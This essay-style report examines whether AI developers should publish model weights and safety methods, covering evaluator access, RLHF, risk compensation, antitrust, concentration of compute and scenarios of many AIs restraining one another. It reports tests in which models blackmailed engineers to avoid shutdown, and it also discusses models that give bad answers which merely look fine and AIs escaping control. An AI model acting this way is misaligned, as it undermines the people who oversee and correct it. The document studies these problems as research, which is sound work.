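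Even black-box access before release can help evaluators find things that ordinary customers wouldn't. A company can remove the filters and provide a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, to show what it can do. But evaluators who find nothing dangerous may still have missed something. Access to the model's internal activity makes their searches more effective, and Charnock and colleagues expect it to reduce the number of dangers that evaluators miss.

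Some evaluators also get information that they could not learn from a model's weights. METR drew on private information about Anthropic's research when it judged that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. Someone who downloaded those models could have tested their abilities, but could not have seen how much they were speeding up work inside Anthropic.

### Can vetted access replace open weights?

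Vetted access gives away much less to competitors. It can still leak information, since grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. But Charnock and colleagues think that serious leaks are unlikely and that companies can reduce the risk with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of what evaluators looked at. *Frontier AI Auditing* also describes "clean teams", whose members can see secrets but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions.

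These precautions take up staff time, and longer evaluations could delay a release, so a company in a close race may want to avoid these safety measures. More private ways of giving access are under development, including protected computers that let an evaluator run tests without seeing the weights. Charnock and colleagues say such tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models.

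Vetting also leaves out most of the people who could help. Finding such variable results after retraining meant repeating the experiments many times with different settings. That is easy for anyone with a copy of the weights and some computing power, but difficult for an evaluator with a few days of black-box access. Companies tend to invite people to look for dangers the company already knows about, while an independent researcher can test an idea that nobody at the company thinks is worth testing.

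The company's control over access may weaken the correction that Bostrom hoped for. If developers are too optimistic about safety, they may allow too little time for testing or choose evaluators who share their assumptions. A legal right to adequate access would help. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means in practice.

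Open weights let many people develop and check safety methods, mostly on weaker models, while vetted evaluators can apply those methods to the strongest models before release, when a company can still change its plans. A company worried about its lead could get much of the benefit of outside scrutiny, and reveal relatively little to rivals, by publishing an older model and giving evaluators white-box access to its newest. If companies keep their strongest models for internal use, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing, outsiders will be able to examine those models only if the companies invite them or the law requires access.

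## Is it always good to publish safety methods?

A safety method can help any developer who knows about it, including one that would never have paid for the research. Bostrom wrote that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't spill over too much into other forms of openness. That condition is hard to meet, because some safety methods also make AI systems more useful. Even a method that only improves safety can backfire if it makes a dangerous system just safe enough that developers choose to use it.

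### What a rival can copy

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has since reduced this behaviour in Claude.

Researchers first trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests, but its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1 per cent.

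Training the model on conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice worked just as well and took only 3 million tokens. The model also did better on a broader audit of its conduct. To produce the conversations, Kutasov and colleagues divided up Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. Claude wrote dilemmas for each part, drafted answers, then rewrote the answers to follow that part more closely. Without the rewriting step, the trained model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

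A competitor can follow these steps with its own model and its own statement of values. It can skip the attempts that failed, and it needs very little data. DeepSeek used more than a thousand times as many tokens to teach its small models to reason. Because the method needs so little data, even a company with little interest in safety might copy it. In the simple race model, halving how much safety slows developers down improves the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead, and publishing a method lets every developer reduce that slowdown.

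Companies also have a reason to keep such methods to themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has tried to get AI companies to compete on safety. When they do, a company that publishes its safety methods gives up part of its advantage. But it also suffers if a rival causes a disaster, which gives it a reason to share them.

It is less clear how often rivals adopt the safety methods they read about. OpenAI used some published protections in its open-weight models, but *Teaching Claude Why* has been public for only seven months, and companies rarely disclose everything they do in training.

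### The safety method behind ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give the answers people prefer. People compare the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Training then steers the first model towards answers the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version in 2017, while he was at OpenAI. He saw it as a first step towards making AI systems do what people want. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained partly with RLHF. Two months later ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

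Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems, and that several more ambitious safety proposals use the same components. He also doubted that RLHF had sped up AI very much, because he thought developers could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good answers, and that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

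Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, thought the effect was much larger. He replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of about $10 billion to investment in AI research. Christiano instead thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and trained for conversation, and because the public hadn't yet noticed how good the underlying models had become.

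Their estimates were closer than they had seemed. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted this and estimated that the increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka still thought the extra money would speed up AI three to five times as much as ordinary investment, because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

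Neither could show how well ChatGPT would have done without RLHF. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF and which behaved so aggressively that he considered it commercially unviable. But the claim about its training was an outsider's guess. Comparisons between OpenAI's own models were also inconclusive, since the company may have changed their training data along with the method.

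This dispute is mostly about whether to do the research, not whether to publish it. OpenAI could have built ChatGPT with RLHF and kept the method secret. Publication affected how quickly other companies could respond with their own chatbots, but that effect is hard to isolate. For example, Anthropic also trains Claude with RLHF, but many of its early employees came from OpenAI and would have known the technique anyway.

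RLHF spread widely because it made products better. A developer with no interest in the control problem still wants a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers. The safety methods most likely to reach careless developers may therefore be those that also improve performance most, and Bostrom's condition would rule those out.

Those developers may also get only part of a solution. Christiano acknowledged that people can approve of bad answers that look fine, so a model trained on their approval may learn to produce such answers. Rivals that copied RLHF gained all of its commercial value without solving the control problem. Christiano still thought it unwise to slow AI down by refusing to make it do what people want. He argued that if researchers held back RLHF, people would underestimate what existing models could do, and progress would be more abrupt when somebody finally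 used the method.

### Telling safety from capability

Interpretability research raises a similar problem, because understanding why a model works can help someone build a better one. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that recognise a pattern from earlier in a text and continue it. Later that year a team led from Stanford was trying to build faster language models. It used tests inspired by this work to find out why an alternative to the transformer that needs less computation performed poorly, then used the results to design an improved version called H3.

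In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that the answer depends on how much a finding would help safety compared with capabilities. They recommended publishing most low-risk work widely. If a finding had a high potential to improve capabilities, they recommended showing it to a few trusted people first.

This requires authors to foresee how others will use their findings, which is difficult. The work on induction heads, for example, explained existing models and did not propose a new design. Withholding everything that might prove useful would also set safety work back, since so much safety research is about interpretability.

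Safety tests don't always separate safety from capability either. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined the results of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed it. For TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Scores on some bias tests were much less closely related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where knowing less counts as safer, more capable models did worse.

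A researcher could therefore improve a model's TruthfulQA score just by making it more capable, and present the result as progress on safety. Publishing that method would mostly help rivals improve performance. But the correlation holds across models, and a particular technique might still make a model more truthful without improving anything else. Authors can show whether it does by also reporting its effect on ordinary capability tests.

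Kutasov and colleagues found that a safety score can also improve without the model becoming much safer in general. When they trained Claude on situations very similar to their tests, it behaved better in the tests but did not improve on separate audits. A company that wanted good scores with little effort could copy that training and ignore the rest of their work. Publishing the audits alongside the method makes it easier for others to notice if a company does this.

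### When a safety improvement increases the risk

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. This is called risk compensation, where people act more boldly because a safety improvement has made each action less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues found that this effect can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety research in a technology race.

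An example with invented numbers shows how. A developer can release a cautious version of its system, worth 10 units to the developer, or a powerful version worth 16. The cautious version has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one has a 10 per cent chance. The developer would lose 100 units in a disaster. On average, the cautious version is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and the powerful one 16 − 10 = 6, so the developer releases the cautious one.

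Now somebody publishes a method that lowers the powerful version's risk to 6 per cent. That version is then worth 16 − 6 = 10, so the developer switches to it. The method has made the powerful version safer, but the switch has raised the chance of disaster from 1 to 6 per cent. A better method that cut the powerful version's risk to 0.5 per cent would also lead the developer to switch, but the chance of disaster would fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

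The last column of the table shows what happens if fiercer competition makes the powerful version worth 20 units instead of 16.

| Disaster risk of the powerful version | Release and risk if it is worth 16 | Release and risk if it is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no new method) | Cautious, 1% | Powerful, 10% |
| 6% (modest improvement) | Powerful, 6% | Powerful, 6% |
| 0.5% (large improvement) | Powerful, 0.5% | Powerful, 0.5% |

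When the powerful version is worth 16, any safety method that leaves its risk between 1 and 7 per cent makes a disaster more likely. When it is worth 20, the developer is already releasing it, so any method that lowers its risk makes a disaster less likely.

The same pattern appears in the full model, in which two states choose between using a risky technology and waiting. In one example, Stafford and colleagues set enmity fairly low, at 0.3, and started one state ahead. If the most powerful version available had more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster with each use, neither state used it before mastering the technology. If the chance was below about 17 per cent, both used it at every stage. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall risk, while one that cut it to nearly zero would lower the overall risk.

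With an enmity of 0.6, the states kept using the most powerful version at higher levels of danger. Safety improvements are more likely to help in such a race, because the participants are already taking risks that they might otherwise take only once the technology was safer. Risk compensation therefore does the least harm in a fierce race, which partly answers the worry about sharing safety methods in one.

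Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it would reduce the danger substantially. Their example is autonomous weapons. Major military powers have held back from using these without human supervision because they fear terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement might persuade governments to use them while serious risks remained. Stafford and colleagues also suggest that researchers could work on making a less powerful version of a technology safer, so that developers have a reason to choose it.

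Waiting to publish has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Large improvements usually grow out of smaller ones, and other researchers can't build on results they haven't seen. A method that is too weak to make a system safe on its own might also do a great deal of good when combined with others. Nobody has measured how strongly AI companies respond to safety improvements. RLHF may have made some of them comfortable releasing more capable models, but they also had strong commercial reasons to do so.

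It is also unclear how well the example fits AI, because its developer has only two versions to choose from. Once the developer has switched to the powerful one, further safety work can only help. But AI developers can keep building more capable systems, and each new safety method may lead them to build a slightly more capable one.

### Sharing only with one another

Companies could instead share safety methods privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company can use this information to decide which flaws to look for, but it would need much more to learn how to train a safer model.

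In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated the safety of each other's models, but only ones already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a case where antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may have kept companies from going further. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say their lawyers' worries about antitrust are a central reason the companies don't collaborate more.

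Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust investigation can deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation. American regulators made it less clear what is allowed when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on possible new guidance (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). Lawfare has suggested that Congress could protect safety work with an exemption like the one that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

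In his September 2026 essay, Amodei similarly wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In their complaint, the consumers rely on public statements and press reports,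 and do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are false. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway.

The lawsuit concerns an agreement to slow down, which is very different from explaining a safety method. A company that learns how to train a better-behaved model can still develop and sell whatever it likes. But a company's lawyers may now worry that asking for permission, even to share a method, could later be used against the company in court.

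In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that regulators should give guidance but Congress should not pass an antitrust exemption. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a particular plan. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that the law allows regulators to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition, citing a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers.

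Those experts were asked about slowing down, so their caution probably overstates the legal risk of sharing methods. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the argument over a waiver. What the law allows is less clear when a conversation about a safety method also touches on unreleased models or launch dates, as it easily might.

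The politics are unfavourable to a broad antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators tried to include one in a defence bill. But the Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to protect themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. There is much less reason to suspect this of a company that gives a safety method away.

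Even if the law allowed it, private sharing would suit only some safety methods. The members of the Frontier Model Forum include one another's closest competitors, so if a developer shared a method that also improves performance, it would reach the companies most able to use it against that developer. Private sharing would also leave out smaller companies and Chinese open-weight developers outside the group, some of which may have the least money to spend on safety research. If a method barely improves performance, its developer can publish it for these companies to use too without losing much of its competitive advantage.

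## Does openness keep AI from being controlled by a few?

Many supporters of openness accept a closer race because they are more afraid of one company or government having AI that nobody else can match. Elon Musk gave this reason when he helped found OpenAI in 2015. In an interview with Steven Levy, which Bostrom quotes, he said that if AI were spread widely, nobody would have an "AI superpower". Musk's AI company now keeps its best models closed, but others have taken up the argument.

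### The case against leaving AI to a few companies

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed in July 2026, makes Musk's point in commercial terms. The signatories expect open weights to increase competition and so keep the economic benefits of AI from ending up in a few hands. They also warn that a few closed models could become single points of failure (summarised in Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, added that open models "enable sovereignty" (Fortune, 2026). A country with its own copy of a model depends less on a foreign supplier.

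Although they sell mostly closed models, Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 signatories by 2 August.

Three providers account for about 88 per cent of the AI model use that American businesses access through programming interfaces, writes Hrant Kostanyan in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026). Kostanyan works for the open-model developer Reflection, which would gain if those customers switched. But independent researchers also worry about concentration. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

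Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, argues that political activists benefit from open-weight models. Someone who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude has to trust the company with her plans, and a government can demand the company's records. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, nobody else sees her questions. She also doesn't need a credit card from a bank that the company trusts. Gladstein, who trains activists for the Human Rights Foundation, concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak for the personal agents that activists need. Many of these benefits don't require the latest model, so they allow for a larger lead than Musk's argument does.

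Even with open weights, most of the power may go to people with technical skills. Kelkar (2026) argues in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* that campaigners for open-source software set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers. By analogy, open weights might move power from a few AI companies to thousands of other firms and programmers, which would prevent a monopoly without giving the public much control.

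Anthropic's chief executive also fears concentrated power, mainly in the hands of governments. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated banning them. He worries that an authoritarian state will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He points out that such a state could do this whether or not it published the weights. His company profits from closed models, but his objection is fair, because openness among companies can't make a government share its own system.

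### Who owns the computing power?

Computing power matters more when developers share their algorithms. Bostrom expected this to favour those who were already rich and powerful, since money buys chips, which governments have some control over. Some people might prefer that to leaving the future to whichever laboratory happened to make a breakthrough. In 2017 he described computing power as fairly widely distributed, including between countries, and thought a single company was less likely to gain control of most of it than to discover a decisive algorithm.

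A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, though no single company controls it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone held about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. Even fewer companies supply the chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the total computing power, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

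Countries' shares are also very unequal. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Smuggling makes Chinese holdings hard to measure, but Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's computing power but only about 4 per cent of the world's. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, yet they would be at a serious disadvantage if everyone published everything and the race depended on chips.

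The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the leading developers were using in December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
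| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. The rest has uses such as running advertising systems and other companies' AI products, so a new developer with enough money can still rent a large amount. Renting may become harder, because Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories could take a much larger share within a few years.

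Publishing algorithms would therefore take away one source of power and make another, hardware, more important. Four of the five largest owners signed the letter in favour of open weights, and so did Nvidia. Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell chips or rent them out, and free models bring them customers. They may be right that open weights increase competition between model developers, but that does little to reduce their control of the hardware.

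To prevent a monopoly, openness also has to include the newest models and has to last. A company that publishes last year's model can still build an enormous advantage with the one it uses internally. If a developer can stop publishing at the critical moment, its earlier openness offers little protection. Bostrom saw that this was a problem for his own advice to be open at first and closed later.

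### How publishing could help a small group win

Bostrom also described a case in which openness makes capture by a small group more likely. He used a model that he admitted was too simple to be realistic. Building an advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. The chance that one researcher finds it within *y* years is

*p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*),

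where e is the mathematical constant. A group of *n* researchers who share their work finds it with probability

*q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*).

When competitors must find all *k* ideas for themselves, an individual with chance *p* of finding each idea has chance *p*^*k* of finding them all. A group with chance *q* per idea has chance *q*^*k*, so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed.

Suppose that *r* is 0.02 and everyone works for five years, so that *ry* is 0.1. One researcher then finds a given idea with probability 0.095, and a group of ten finds it with probability 0.632. If the AI needs three ideas, the group's advantage depends on how many of them are already public:

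| Ideas still to find | One researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three (none public) | 0.09% | 25% | 293 times |
| Two | 0.9% | 40% | 44 times |
| One (all but the last public) | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 times |

Publishing the first two ideas raises the group's chance of success from 25 to 63 per cent, but it makes the individual about 110 times more likely to succeed. If ten researchers work alone in competition with the group, the chance that any of them succeeds is under 1 per cent when nothing is public. It rises to 63 per cent, the same as the group's, when only the last idea is missing.

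Whether this is dangerous depends on what happens after someone finds the last idea. Bostrom imagined that computers would already be powerful enough for a final algorithm to set off an explosion in AI's intelligence. Because earlier research had been shared, even a tiny team would need only that algorithm, and could then keep it secret, run it, overtake everyone else and control the future.

That scenario seems unlikely while the leading developers each use the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of chips or more. The model leaves out computing power. A more plausible small group today would be a company with plenty of chips but fewer researchers than its rivals. It could combine their published ideas with one of its own. Bostrom concluded that openness could increase or reduce the influence of existing powers, depending on whether hardware or ideas turned out to be scarcer.

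Disclosing capabilities and publishing code could have opposite effects on who ends up controlling AI. If companies reveal what their systems can do, a government can see when to take over a leading project, but publishing code lets developers in many countries use it and leaves less for any one government to seize. Bostrom thought the value of a government takeover would depend partly on who would otherwise have the AI.

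### Do investors think openness matters?

Financial markets offer indirect evidence about what people expect from open and closed AI. Björkegren studied American government bonds around 24 closed and 23 open-weight language model releases between late 2022 and August 2025. He measured how yields changed, relative to the general trend, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones.

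In theory, inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates rise if people expect either enormous abundance or extinction, because both give them less reason to save. On this reading, investors thought open releases made an extreme future more likely and closed releases made one less likely. But either expectation would raise yields, so even this reading doesn't show whether investors thought openness was good.

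Yields may also have moved for more ordinary reasons. Open models let more kinds of company build their own AI, and those companies may borrow to pay for it, which would push interest rates up. Some of the movement reflected expected inflation. Yields on 30-year inflation-protected bonds fell by only 7 to 10 points around closed releases and rose by 7 to 9 around open ones, and the rise was not statistically significant.

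The sample is small, and Björkegren had to assume the release dates were unrelated to other news affecting bonds. In some of his checks, the rise around open releases was hard to tell apart from the general trend. The difference between open and closed releases held up better, and neither the models' performance nor whether the open ones were Chinese seemed to explain it. That suggests licensing itself might matter, but another difference between the releases could still be the cause.

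Share prices are more direct evidence on the monopoly argument. If investors expected open models to spread the profits from AI, shares in the largest technology companies should fall when developers release open models. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. But many differences were not statistically significant, and for Google and Amazon the difference slightly reversed when Björkegren included all 47 releases.

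### Why Bostrom still thought openness increased the risk

Even if openness spreads power, Bostrom thought its political effects were probably bad for humanity's long-term survival. He distinguished between a small group capturing the future and a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can solve major global coordination problems. A singleton could be a worldwide democracy or a worldwide dictatorship, so one can oppose capture by a few and still want a singleton. Openness makes both capture and a singleton less likely, because it leaves more independent powers that would have to agree.

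Bostrom feared that some future technology would make attack much easier than defence. For example, it might become cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural environment but remain far too expensive to protect against it. With many independent powers, somebody would probably release it eventually, whether by accident, as blackmail or in a war. If each power had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so each year, to use an invented figure, the chance of at least one release over a century would be 26 per cent with three powers and 63 per cent with ten.

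He was also concerned about digital minds, AI systems whose own welfare might matter. Their owners would have an incentive to keep copying them until an additional copy, working as hard as possible, earned only enough to cover its electricity and hardware. If one country passed laws to protect them, the work could move to another, since software crosses borders easily. Only worldwide coordination could reliably prevent this.

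Bostrom called a lower chance of monopoly "attractive" but wrote that a lower chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic". He did not explain in detail how he weighed the two, and others could weigh them differently. A small group with a monopoly on AI might impose a permanent tyranny, which would also be an existential catastrophe by his definition because humanity would lose its potential. His verdict holds only if this danger is smaller than the danger that a divided world fails to contain some future technology, and he did not estimate either one.

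Someone who gives priority to people alive now may disagree, because they mainly want to be sure of some share of the benefits. Suppose ten groups compete and each person belongs to one of them. If the winner takes everything, each person has a one-in-ten chance of sharing in the benefits. Dividing the benefits equally guarantees everyone a share, and if a tenth of the total gives each group's members nearly everything they could want, that share is worth almost ten times as much to them as the gamble.

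### Would many AIs restrain one another?

Altman hoped in 2015 that many AI systems would together contain the occasional bad one. Bostrom described what this might require. Different developers would give their AIs different goals, and no AI or alliance of AIs would be strong enough to take over. The AIs would compete to offer people good deals, as companies compete for customers and investors. A single developer would have little reason to create such a balance, since an AI with different goals would not work entirely in that developer's interest.

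But companies behave tolerably because states enforce laws against them. Bostrom thought seventeenth-century Europe might be a better comparison if no state were strong enough to do the same with AIs. The AIs would be the great powers, and humans would be the small principalities trying to ally with the winning side. This balance might not last either, because one alliance could make a breakthrough that the others couldn't match.

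AIs that restrained one another might still not protect people. Bostrom pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them. Systems can also cause problems together that none would cause alone. He cited the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in under an hour, as a sign that even very simple trading programs can interact badly.

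The shared flaws that Bostrom feared could weaken the balance further. Suppose there are five AIs, and each design has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that lets the AI escape control. The table compares five unrelated designs with five copies of one design.

| | Five unrelated designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI escapes control | 41% | 10% |
| All five escape control | 0.001% | 10% |

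If a single uncontrolled AI is enough to cause a disaster, the shared design is safer. If the other four could contain it, unrelated designs are far safer, because at least one sound system will almost always remain. Altman's argument assumes that the others could contain it, so anyone who relies on that argument has a strong reason to want varied designs. Real systems would fall between the two columns, because developers who start from the same model retrain it in different ways.

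Bostrom offered no measurements to support his theoretical point about shared flaws. Many developers now adapt the same few open-weight families, such as Qwen and Llama, which fits his concern. But closed language models also descend from the transformer and can share flaws with open ones, so secrecy doesn't guarantee variety. Bostrom considered the net effect of openness on variety ambiguous, because openness could produce more developers as well as more similar designs.

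Today's supporters of open weights make a narrower version of Altman's argument about hacking. According to Xinhua, the signatories of the July letter wrote that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. This argument also depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence. A hospital can use a downloaded model to look for weaknesses in its own computers, but an attacker can use the same model to look for them too. The hospital may need weeks to repair a weakness that the attacker can exploit in an afternoon.

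## What lies between publishing everything and publishing nothing?

A developer can publish a method after a delay, release a weaker version of a model first, or tell only a government what it has found. Such compromises might give safety researchers much of what they need while helping rivals less. Bostrom's compromise was about timing, and it depends on how close the race is to its decisive stage.

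### Open now, closed later

Bostrom thought a project could publish at first and stop when the dangerous stage begins, since early work would probably have spread anyway by the last stage of the race.

How early to stop publishing depends on how quickly rivals learn things in other ways. If they would discover a method themselves within seven months, publishing it today affects the race for about seven months. If the decisive stage is equally likely to begin at any time in the next five years, the chance that it begins in those seven months is 12 per cent. If the period is two years instead of five, the chance is 29 per cent. The real risk is somewhat higher, because rivals who get one method early can use it to find the next.

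Bostrom saw two difficulties with this plan. One is that a company that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not committed itself to sharing the benefits of AI. A firm custom or a hard-to-break promise could bind the company, but then it could not stop publishing at the dangerous stage.

He raised the other difficulty in a footnote. If going from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a developer that starts open may lose an option it will later want.

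Since 2017, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all become less open without much difficulty, OpenAI despite its founding promises. This eases the concern in the footnote but makes the problem of commitment more worrying, because rivals have little reason to believe that a company that publishes today will share its most powerful system.

If the decisive stage is near, Bostrom's advice implies that leading developers should stop publishing new methods now but keep sharing safety methods and goals. That possibility is worth taking seriously because METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI described their fears to Mills. Neither the estimate nor the fears show when the stage will begin. When in doubt, a company has reason to close early, because it can still publish its papers later but can't withdraw them once they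 are out.

But a company that wanted secrecy for profit could use the same argument. It would also need another way to promise its rivals a share of the benefits, such as the shared ownership that Bostrom proposed in 2025. Otherwise the rivals would have more reason to rush.

### What companies publish now

In spring 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the report, which relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. They said the company wanted to protect its edge in AI. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One of the scientists said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers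 for general use now", according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

DeepMind blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad (ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*). It also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). A company that withheld research only for safety reasons would have no reason to hide its own models' poor results. The commercial motive here is fairly clear, and the secrecy may have deprived safety researchers of useful information.

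OpenAI publishes plans for managing risks and has released the weights of gpt-oss, but not those of its strongest models or the full methods behind them. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, data and training method. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered.

Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model, but it publishes safety methods in enough detail for others to copy. It also removed evidence from METR's report, which it could have done for either safety or commercial reasons. Publishing the safety methods is better evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, because it gives rivals something they can use, though it may also help Anthropic's reputation and recruitment.

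Meta now keeps its newest model closed, but it was selective about what it published even when it was more open. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit it to publishing one. Researchers could not check how Meta had decided that the release was safe, even though rivals could download the weights.

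The main Chinese developers that release weights also teach competitors much more about building a model than about making it safe. Casper and colleagues searched developers' reports on sixteen popular open-weight models for five kinds of safeguard. The reports on DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of them, and Alibaba's report on Qwen3 had at most three sentences on filtering its training data. Google's report on Gemma 3 had no more than that. These companies may have done more than they reported.

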